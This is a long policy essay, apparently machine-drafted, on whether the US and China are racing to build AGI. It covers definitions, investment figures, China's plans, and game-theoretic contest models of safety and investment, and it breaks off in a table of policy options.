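# How a race to build artificial general intelligence could shape national policy, public procurement and innovation strategy

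## What an AGI race is and how governments can act on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a skilled person. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all fields. Neither term has an official definition, and researchers, companies and legislators draw the lines in different places. An AGI race is a competition in which each party hurries because it expects a large advantage from reaching AGI first. In late 2026 the leading parties are a few American companies, which already earn tens of billions of dollars a year from AI.

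Such a race changes what a government has reason to do. A finance ministry that sees AI as another promising industry may leave it to investors. But if it believes that a rival country will have AGI in three years, and that whoever builds it first will stay ahead permanently, it has reason to fund AI, buy it, restrict it or even build it without waiting for firm evidence. So it matters whether there is a race, who is in it and what they would win.

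### Why the definition matters

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind refers instead to "most cognitive tasks", as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out. A system that did the paid work of accountants and programmers but learned nothing from one week to the next might meet OpenAI's definition but fail a cognitive test. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cognitive test that compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, which has since been superseded, scored 57%. Long-term memory was among the worst gaps.

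Those scores appear in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field from the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of its text and RAND's staff checked it. The report also shows how much a forecast can depend on the definition. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap reflects a real difference, because employers have to adopt a machine before it replaces anyone, but different phrasings of the same question can also shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. In policy exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants recommended very different measures depending on what they took AGI to be and how much warning they thought they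 had.

The definition of AGI matters most when something has to happen once AGI arrives. Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early backer, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through the companies' announcements. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose to settle a dispute. By late 2024 journalists had reported a stricter test, which defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any claim of AGI. In April 2026 they agreed on payments that run to 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, which Willison reads as the end of the clause.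 The companies seem to have concluded that they were better off without the threshold, even though they had billions at stake and strong reasons to define it precisely.

Legislators also have difficulty defining AGI. In its defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to plan for advanced AI, including AGI, but did not define AGI. According to Lawfare, a national security law publication, an earlier draft referred to systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks".

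The meaning of "superintelligence" is even less settled. In late September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban it. As The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains, the House version covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Within a week, President Trump had signed an order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence". Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" instead. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a client note from the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that for now the new term has the same statutory meaning as the old one. Under that definition, a program that sorts a department's incoming mail may count as Super Intelligence.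 The order gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a definition for Congress to consider.

### Different races under one name

Companies compete for customers, investors and researchers. States compete for military strength, income and influence, and a state can take part without training a single model, by helping the companies on its own soil and hindering those elsewhere. American officials talk openly in these terms. In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" whose task, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) quotes it, is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". (Whether China's leaders are trying to reach AGI first is a separate question, and a contested one.)

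The race between companies is distinct from the race between countries, and their interests can conflict. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company, the leading maker of AI chips, sell a powerful chip called the H200 to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of both parties in Congress have since pushed for tighter limits. The sales would be good business for Nvidia, but legislators who think in terms of a race with China would see them as helping the other side. Some changes in the corporate race would also matter little to the national one. If Anthropic overtook OpenAI, their shareholders would be greatly affected, but America's standing would change rather little.

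Inventing AGI is also different from selling AI or putting it to use. Sarma and colleagues separate three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it reaches widely used products; and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. American factories began adopting electricity two to four decades before productivity gains showed across the sector. The delay may be much shorter for software, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Still, a country that came second in invention could do very well from diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. Competition to sell AI also doesn't need to have a single winner. In November 2026 Anthropic priced its new top model a fifth below the previous one, and the Chinese company Alibaba released a model at a fraction of that price, according to TecAdmin's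 *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). This looks like an ordinary competitive market, which by itself gives a government no reason to act as though the opportunity were about to disappear.

### Why a party might hurry

The first AGI might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Second place would then be worth almost nothing, however close the finish, so it could make sense to spend heavily for a slightly better chance of coming first. *'Artificial general intelligence', economic development and public policy*, by the economists Naudé and Dimitri, assumes that the race is winner-takes-all and that the first company or government lab to succeed could use the technology to dominate the world. With present models the lead has kept changing hands, though someone who believes in the winner-takes-all prize can reply that AGI would break this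 pattern.

A company that doubts AGI is near can also have good reason to hurry, because it can earn money from progress along the way. Naudé and Dimitri call this an intermediate prize, and it has become large. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion.

Fear, unlike greed, can make a lab hurry even when it sincerely wants everyone to slow down, because a lab that slows down alone gives up the lead to those that don't. Anthropic's recent conduct is at least consistent with this. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Two months later, outside reviewers found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid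 Slowdown Calls* (2026). This doesn't prove that fear of rivals was the cause, since a company whose tools improve will speed up anyway.

The remaining reason for haste is that AI may speed up AI research. If it does, the leader's better models would help it build the next ones sooner, and a small lead could grow. Anthropic says its model Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). OpenAI described a model it released in February 2026 as its first that was "instrumental in creating itself". Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect AGI to be far off should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's 26% is below that threshold, although "leads" and "substantially automates" may not mean the same thing.

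METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data on training, computing capacity and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic's model development was moving at 1.3 to 3 times its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, with little confidence in the exact share. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) notes that METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate the models' abilities, and that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mostly as an assistant. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful to the public case. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts partly by saying that the details could show other developers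 how to go faster. Competition between developers is therefore one reason the public has to take an important measurement of the race partly on trust.

### The companies and the money in late 2026

Either two or three companies are at the frontier, depending on the index used. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, gave the top five places in its October ranking to Anthropic and OpenAI, with 58 points for the leader and 50 for Google's best model. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Google was closer to the front that month than at any time since February on a different index, kept by the research group Epoch AI. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run once the developer publishes them, trailed by 12 points on Artificial Analysis's ranking. The gap was 3 points before the firm changed its tests, so the change may explain some of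 the widening.

The order of the leading developers changes often. Between 9 and 18 November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead Artificial Analysis's ranking with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

The money behind the AGI race comes overwhelmingly from private companies. Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In January they planned to spend at least $640 billion over the year. By the end of October the planned total had risen to $720–740 billion, including $220 billion from Amazon. These totals cover everything the companies build, but most of the third-quarter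 spending went on chips and server sites. Bank of America estimates that investment by the largest data-centre operators could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, as reported in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

It is less certain that investors will keep paying. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left over after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, and a shortfall of $45.2 billion a year later. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, also reports that the big four lost nearly $900 billion in market value after publishing their results. A government can't expect a modest grant to change the course of companies this large. But if investors lose patience, the same companies may ask for public money, and their obvious argument would be that the country is in a race with a foreign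 rival.

### What a government can do

Economists usually justify government intervention by pointing to an externality, a harm or benefit to others that someone doesn't take into account when making a choice. For example, a bar that plays loud music until three in the morning earns more money but keeps its neighbours awake. Similarly, a lab that skips a month of safety testing to launch before its rival gains a month's lead, but a faulty model could harm anyone.

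A public good raises a different problem. One person's use of a street lamp leaves just as much light for others, and people who haven't paid can't be stopped from using it, so selling street light isn't a viable business. Published AI safety research is similar. Every lab can use it, including those that paid nothing, so each has some reason to wait for another to do the work.

Racing makes both problems worse, because care and generosity cost more when a rival is close behind. It also gives officials a motive of quite another kind, which is to see their own side win. The same tools serve either purpose:

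- Funding research. A race could lead a government to pay for the safety work that hurried labs neglect, or for more powerful AI, if it fears falling behind.
- Buying. Public procurement is the purchase of goods and services by government bodies, as when a town orders school meals. Fear that a rival's army or civil service will adopt AI sooner gives a government reason to buy early and in quantity. Naudé and Dimitri would use procurement, along with taxes on AI, to steer developers towards cooperation and openness.
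- Subsidising. This belongs to industrial policy, government action that favours particular industries or firms: a region that gives a carmaker cheap land and a tax holiday to build its factory there is practising it. In a race the case for subsidy shifts from local jobs to having enough compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs) at home before a rival does.
- Restricting exports. If compute sets the pace, withholding chips from a rival looks like a way to gain ground without running any faster.
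- Regulating. A race tempts a government to loosen its rules so that domestic companies can move quickly, yet it also strengthens the case for a common rule, a limit that binds all competitors at once so that none loses by being careful.
- Building AGI itself. Officials who come to think AGI too valuable or too dangerous to leave in private hands might take over the work, alone or with allies.

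## Whether the United States and China are racing to build AGI

American officials often defend a decision about AI by saying that otherwise China will get there first. Whether this is a good defence depends on what China would be first to achieve. American and Chinese companies compete to sell AI, and both governments want their industries to use it. But a country can pursue these goals without rushing to build AGI in the belief that coming second is worthless. There is little public evidence that China's government is rushing in this way, and the American record is more mixed than officials' speeches suggest.

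### What American officials mean by a race

The Trump administration released its main statement on AI, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", on 23 July 2025. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes it as a policy for keeping American supremacy in a race with China. The plan has three pillars. The first aims to speed up innovation by cutting regulation, encouraging open-weight models and getting government departments, including the military, to use AI. The second aims to build infrastructure by easing permits for chip factories and energy projects and expanding the electricity grid. The third aims to sell American AI to allies, enforce export controls more strictly and counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

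The summary on the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page opens with a race for "global dominance" in AI but never uses the term AGI. It attributes economic growth to the uses of technology, and many of its items concern adoption. Some of Trump's advisers have had little interest in AGI. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", said that winning means the world runs on American technology rather than China's. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. This kind of race looks more like the competition between phone operating systems than the race for the atomic bomb.

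The Biden administration came closer to believing in an AGI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that spread among its officials after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would dominate for good. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how a general concern in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of AI became a concern about China. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts the commission among the advocates of racing, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who have said that democracies need to develop AGI before authoritarian states do.

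President Trump describes the race in more winner-takes-all terms than his Action Plan does. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower progress, Trump told reporters that he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). He also suggested that winning would help to deal with AI's risks, as AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports. At the United Nations later that month, he rejected global controls on AI and said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" (Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’* has the speech). On 29 September he said that the race would have a winner and a loser, and doubted that anyone could come second. He gave no timescale or terms for the contest, as Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Назван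 исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026) points out, so nobody could tell when it was over or who had won.

His administration's conduct doesn't fit this language very well. It let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes this decision as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently adopted a racing posture. Shortly before Trump's remarks about winners and losers, the White House had also announced an agreement with China on a channel for discussing AI incidents. Katzke and Futerman (2025) help explain this conduct in *The Manhattan Trap*. In their account, the dominant view in American politics is that the country should keep a general technological advantage over China, which a government can want without racing to superintelligence.

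### What Beijing has committed itself to

American fears of losing to China go back to 2017, when China's State Council released its "New Generation AI Development Plan". The plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, and people in Washington soon compared the challenge with the space race. However, the 2030 goal covered the whole AI industry and was not a plan to build AGI before anyone else.

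China's later plans have put more weight on using AI. The "AI Plus" initiative of 2025 follows the pattern of "Internet Plus", a 2015 programme to bring the internet into ordinary industries. It aims to spread AI through the economy, raise growth and cope with demographic problems. According to Transformer, it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The current five-year plan, published in March 2026, does commit the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this as a cautious phrase that ties Beijing to no particular approach. It could also be the start of a greater focus on AGI, since the term was absent from AI Plus but appeared in the country's main economic plan within about a year. The translation leaves some doubt, because the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with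 many uses more than a mind that rivals ours.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the Communist Party sees AI as a tool for meeting its economic, political and social goals over the next five years or so. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Graham Webster, a researcher at Stanford, finds that Chinese debate contains little of the American story in which one lab makes a breakthrough that begins a new era for humanity.

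Official documents can't settle whether a country is racing, because a government racing in secret would have good reason to publish modest plans. Transformer also notes that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise China's compute, which a state-led push for AGI would probably require. This is better evidence, because even a secret effort would need chips. Rendall and colleagues add that neither the United States nor China has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

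Some of China's actions suggest that it regards AI as a strategic matter. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of a trillion yuan in investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. A government could do both to protect an important industry, whatever it thought about AGI. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report describing China as starting to talk about superintelligence.

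The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, however, have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer doubts that they are spending enough to do it, and compares the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. The comparison is weak because it leaves out what a large company like Alibaba can spend from its own profits. Still, American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese developers are racing too, but towards efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, partly because they have fewer advanced chips.

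Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs an institute for AGI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both think AGI will have to act in the physical world. If they are right, America's lead in language models may give it little advantage in developing AGI.

On the other side, a working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one between perhaps five companies and the other between the two superpowers. The sources that dispute this view are closely connected. Transformer's article draws on a paper its writer co-wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whose work Rendall and colleagues also cite heavily, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be. Even so, China's plans and spending are more consistent with seeking wide adoption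 of AI than with trying to reach AGI first. Several Chinese companies do want AGI, though, and Beijing could decide to back them.

### How far behind China is

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the 12-point lag of open-weight models in Artificial Analysis's October ranking is also a rough measure of how far China is behind. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Chinese developers as doggedly pursuing the American models, sometimes a bit closer and sometimes a bit further away.

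The 12 points can't be converted into months, and some of them may come from the firm's change of tests. American companies also publish some open-weight models, and a Chinese company can keep its best model private, so "open-weight" doesn't mean Chinese. The ranking covers only models that outsiders can test, so it misses any that labs in either country use only internally. An overall score can also hide large differences between skills. A model might be close behind at hacking, which matters a great deal for security, but far behind at doing research.

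Even a perfect measure of the gap between American and Chinese models wouldn't show that China could take the lead, because a follower can study models that already exist. It also wouldn't show what China's government wants. A lab that stays a few months behind might be trying hard to win, or it might be content to offer customers a nearly equivalent model at a lower price.

People on both sides of the policy argument can cite a small gap between American and Chinese labs. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, on the day Trump returned to office, Sacks said it showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order on AI. The Lowy commentary draws nearly the opposite lesson. It argues that if Chinese labs are close behind, they could probably build superintelligence soon after the Americans, just as other countries built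 nuclear weapons after the United States did, and the United States would have no monopoly unless its advantage was immediately decisive.

### Whether inventing AGI first would matter most

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain more from spreading a major technology than from inventing it. He thinks the common view that a country rises by dominating a new industry and taking the profits while its lead lasts misses how general-purpose technologies work. Electricity and machine tools, for example, made many industries more productive, but only over decades, as firms redesigned their work around them. The advantage went to countries with plenty of ordinary engineers and good links between universities and industry, even if the best inventors worked elsewhere. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry,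 but the United States became the largest industrial power as its manufacturers widely adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. A century later, Japan did very well in electronics without overtaking the United States, where computing spread more widely.

If AI is similar, a government that puts all its effort into reaching AGI first may neglect the more important contest. China's emphasis on adoption would then be a reasonable way to compete for power. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says this approach suits a country with strong industry, plenty of sector-specific data and many mid-level engineers.

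The reply is that AGI would remove both conditions Ding's argument depends on. One is that being first has limited value. The owner of AGI could set it to work on AI research, whereas an inventor of electric motors couldn't use them to invent the next technology much faster. Rendall and colleagues add that the speed-up could extend from software to chips and chipmaking. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, more than half the participants gave at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

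The other is slow adoption. Electrification was slow partly because factories needed engineers to redesign them, and engineers take years to train. AGI could do much of the engineering itself, and its owner could run as many copies as the available compute allowed. A country might then gain a skilled workforce about as fast as it could build data centres.

I don't think that this defeats Ding's argument, but it does limit it to AI that falls short of AGI.

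Sceptics such as the political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, add that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. An AGI could design a better power station in an afternoon, but workers would still need years to build it. The dispute therefore depends on how much faster research would go and how much of the economy would have to wait for construction, permits and customers.

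### Who gains from talk of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of describing AI development as a race from those of an actual race, which include careless work on safety and a greater risk of conflict. They accepted that this language partly reflected real changes, such as China's ambitious national goals. In his later essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and attributed the story that China is racing to superintelligence almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

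Those companies have often found the story useful. According to Transformer, Altman sought billions in public money for OpenAI in 2017 by warning American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. Scale AI, which warned Congress about Chinese military spending on AI, won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. When California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would let China take the lead. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race story a critical asset for American AI companies because it brings them government patronage. The story also appeals to both parties. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell on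 the need to beat China.

An interested party can still be right. A stronger reason for legislators to be suspicious is that people use the same race to justify opposite policies. Amodei cites it in favour of tighter limits on chip sales to China, while Nvidia says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Someone who agrees that there is a race still has to work out which policy would help, and the answer may depend on whether the prize is AGI or market share.

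### How a mistaken belief can start a race

Suppose neither government is racing, but the United States comes to believe that China is. It funds its own labs, loosens their rules and announces that it intends to dominate. Chinese officials can't observe American intentions directly, so they judge by these actions and conclude that they must not fall behind. They fund a secret national AGI project. American intelligence agencies discover the project and report that the original fear was correct. By then China is racing, which makes it hard to show that the fear was mistaken at first.

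Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and holding back while the other races is worth nothing. Washington should hold back if it thinks the chance of Chinese restraint is above 60%, since 60% of 10 is 6. If alarming reports lower its estimate from 80% to 50%, it should race, although nothing in China has changed. Once Beijing sees this, restraint is worth nothing to it and racing is worth 6, so it races too, and each country gets 6 instead of 10.

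There are signs of the early steps. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted. But there is little sign yet of the later steps. Eight months after the Action Plan, China's five-year plan still mentioned only exploring paths to AGI.

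Advocates of racing usually answer that China would race whatever the United States did, as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes. If so, American restraint would only give China the lead. Advocates of restraint assume that Beijing's choice depends partly on Washington's, as Babic and Wong (2026) do when they urge both countries to look for common ground with friends and rivals alike. The two sides can therefore disagree about how China would respond even if they agree on every payoff in the stag hunt.

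### Planning for a race that may not exist

A government can act before it knows whether China is racing to build AGI. It can't rule out that Beijing is hiding its aims or will change them, and if AGI did bring a decisive advantage, a late start might be impossible to make up. That is a good reason to prepare but a weaker reason to race, because governments can't rule out many possibilities, and if China isn't racing, starting a race would create its dangers and might lead China to join.

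Some preparations are worthwhile whether or not the United States and China are racing. Protecting labs from theft would preserve a lead in a race, and would keep dangerous models from criminals even without one. Safety research would also be useful in both cases, as would a channel through which the two governments can ask each other about alarming incidents. Intelligence agencies could also watch for signs of a Chinese AGI project, such as a sudden concentration of chips under state control or new secrecy around leading researchers. By contrast, a crash programme to build AGI makes most sense if the rival is already racing, and is the step most likely to make the rival start if it isn't.

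Preparing for AGI is hard to distinguish from racing to build it. Chinese officials would struggle to tell whether the United States had built a large new data centre to run hospital software or to train the first AGI. A government that only wants to be prepared therefore has reason to show the other side what it is doing, even though some of what it shows could help a rival that is racing.

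## A contest model of the race and the four policies drawn from it

A stag hunt models only whether a country races or holds back, but a government choosing between policies also needs to know how much each competitor will spend, how many will compete and how careful they will be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how rivalry affects how careful competitors are in *Racing to the Precipice*. Naudé and Dimitri (2018) modelled spending in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, and used their model to argue for four policies: prizes for intermediate results, public procurement, a tax on unfriendly AGI (by which they mean AGI that isn't aligned with human welfare) and changes to patent law.

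### How rivals trade safety for speed

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. For example, a team with a capability of 1.4 and a safety level of 1 scores 0.4, and loses to a team with a capability of 1 and a safety level of 0.5, which scores 0.5. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster, so the winner in this example has a 50% chance of causing one.

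A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and a team's own success is worth 1. How much a team values a rival's success depends on the enmity between them. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but it also adds some risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when each team's safety equals m / (e × n), where n is the number of teams, e is their enmity and m is the highest capability a team can have. If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. If m and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Each of the five teams has only a one-in-five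 chance of winning, so a small cut in its safety adds less to the risk of disaster than the same cut would with two teams.

The risk falls if enmity falls. It also falls if capability varies more between teams, because skipping precautions then seldom decides who wins. More surprisingly, the risk usually rises as the teams learn more about each other. The formulas give these risks of disaster when enmity is 1 and capability can be anything from 0 to 2:

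| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks. If every team's capability is public, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3.

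Both patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer. With an enmity of 0.5 and capability of up to 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five is seldom weak. If enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

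In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to complete ignorance, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's labs are better informed, because Artificial Analysis scores the leading public models and each lab can try its rivals' products on the day of release. The present race is therefore closer to the lower rows of the table, although labs can still hide unreleased models.

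The paper suggests encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and favouring lines of research in which teams gain little from carelessness. It doesn't explain how a government could get teams to merge or keep a team from entering the race. Naudé and Dimitri set out to answer that question.

### Who invests when the winner takes all

Naudé and Dimitri treat the race as an all-pay contest, in which every entrant bears the cost of its effort whether it wins or loses. Two teams compete for a prize worth 1. If one team invests x and its rival invests y, the team's chance of winning is:

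a × x / (b + x + y)

Here a is the team's highest possible chance of success, however much it spends, and b measures how hard the research is for that team. If b is large, a team needs heavy investment to bring its chance close to a, even with no rival. Each unit of investment costs the team c. All three numbers can differ between teams. The two teams' chances needn't add up to 1, since AGI may prove too hard for both.

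A team in this model wants the best chance of winning it can get without expecting to lose money. So it keeps investing until its expected winnings just cover its costs, which happens when x + y equals a / c − b. This number, the team's competition coefficient, is the largest total investment by both teams at which this team still breaks even.

Only the team with the highest coefficient invests, and only if that coefficient is positive. For example, suppose a raffle has a $100 prize and tickets cost Ann $1 each and Bob $2. Each ticket either of them buys makes the others less valuable. On average, Ann at least breaks even until the total passes 100 tickets, but Bob loses money once it passes 50. If both want the best chance of winning they can get without expecting to lose money, Ann keeps buying after 50 and Bob does better to buy none. The same reasoning applies to more than two teams.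 Teams that tie for the highest coefficient can divide the investment in any proportion.

In an invented example, team 1 has a = 0.4, b = 1 and c = 0.1, so its coefficient is 0.4 / 0.1 − 1 = 3. Team 2 has the same a and finds the research easier (b = 0.5), but it pays more for each unit of investment (c = 0.16), so its coefficient is 2. Team 1 invests 3 and wins with probability 0.4 × 3 / (1 + 3) = 0.30. The investment costs 0.30, so team 1 breaks even. If team 2 then invested 0.1, it would pay 0.016 and win about 0.011 on average, so it stays out.

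Team 1 would invest 3 even if team 2 didn't exist, which is odd for a model of a race. It spends that much because it wants AGI at any price it can cover. The basic model therefore can't show how much of a lab's haste comes from competition.

The result changes if team 1 tries to make as much profit as it can. It then stops well short of breaking even: alone, it would invest only 1. That leaves room for team 2, which still spends all it can afford. Team 1 ends up investing 0.75 and team 2 invests 1.25, with chances of 0.10 and 0.20. The weaker team is now twice as likely to win, because it is willing to give up all its profit for a better chance. (The paper's literature review has this effect the wrong way round, though its conclusion has it right.)

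Naudé and Dimitri don't work out what happens if both teams maximise profit. With the same numbers, both would invest, and their chances of winning would be about 0.16 and 0.09. So the finding that only one team invests depends heavily on the assumption that the leader cares about winning rather than profit.

### The predicted field and the real one

Naudé and Dimitri conclude from the model that the number of teams competing for AGI is unlikely ever to be very large. In 2018 they thought perhaps half a dozen could compete seriously. They pointed out that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning.

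The number has held up well. Two or three companies are now at the frontier, and a handful of others are trying to catch up. The patent figures were a poor guide to which companies these would be. Google is the only one of the three patent leaders among them, and Anthropic, which topped the November ranking, didn't exist in 2018.

The small number of competitors is only weak evidence for the model, though. The model predicts a single investor unless coefficients tie exactly, but several companies are investing enormous sums, including Meta, which is not at the top of the rankings. Profit-seeking could explain why they all take part, and so could optimism, since a company that overrates its chances will enter when it should stay out. The price of a large data centre would also keep most companies out whatever their motives, and the model doesn't include this cost of entry.

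Naudé and Dimitri find the small number of competitors reassuring because Armstrong and colleagues showed that more teams usually bring more danger. But in the table above, the risk of disaster is 42% with only two teams. When capabilities are public, the leader's level of care depends on its margin over the runner-up, so three closely matched labs could be more dangerous than a dozen with one far ahead. The lead has changed often enough in 2026 to suggest that the margins are thin.

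### Prizes for intermediate results

Naudé and Dimitri don't think a ban on AGI research is feasible, so they look for ways to change what competitors can expect to gain. One is a second prize, which both teams can win, for AI that is advanced but falls short of AGI. The formula for a team's chance of reaching only this lesser result is the same as the one for reaching AGI, except that the upper limit is d instead of a.

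Suppose the second prize is worth 0.4 and d is 0.5 for both teams. Team 1 can now expect more from each unit of investment, so its coefficient rises from 3 to 5. Team 2's rises from 2 to 3.25, and it still stays out. The table compares this prize with a 50% tax on whatever a team earns from AGI:

| Policy | Team 1's coefficient | Team 2's coefficient | Who invests | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
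| None | 3 | 2 | Team 1 | 0.30 |
| Second prize | 5 | 3.25 | Team 1 | 0.33 |
| Tax on team 1 only | 1 | 2 | Team 2 | 0.32 |
| Tax on both teams | 1 | 0.75 | Team 1 | 0.20 |
| Second prize and tax on both | 3 | 2 | Team 1 | 0.30 |

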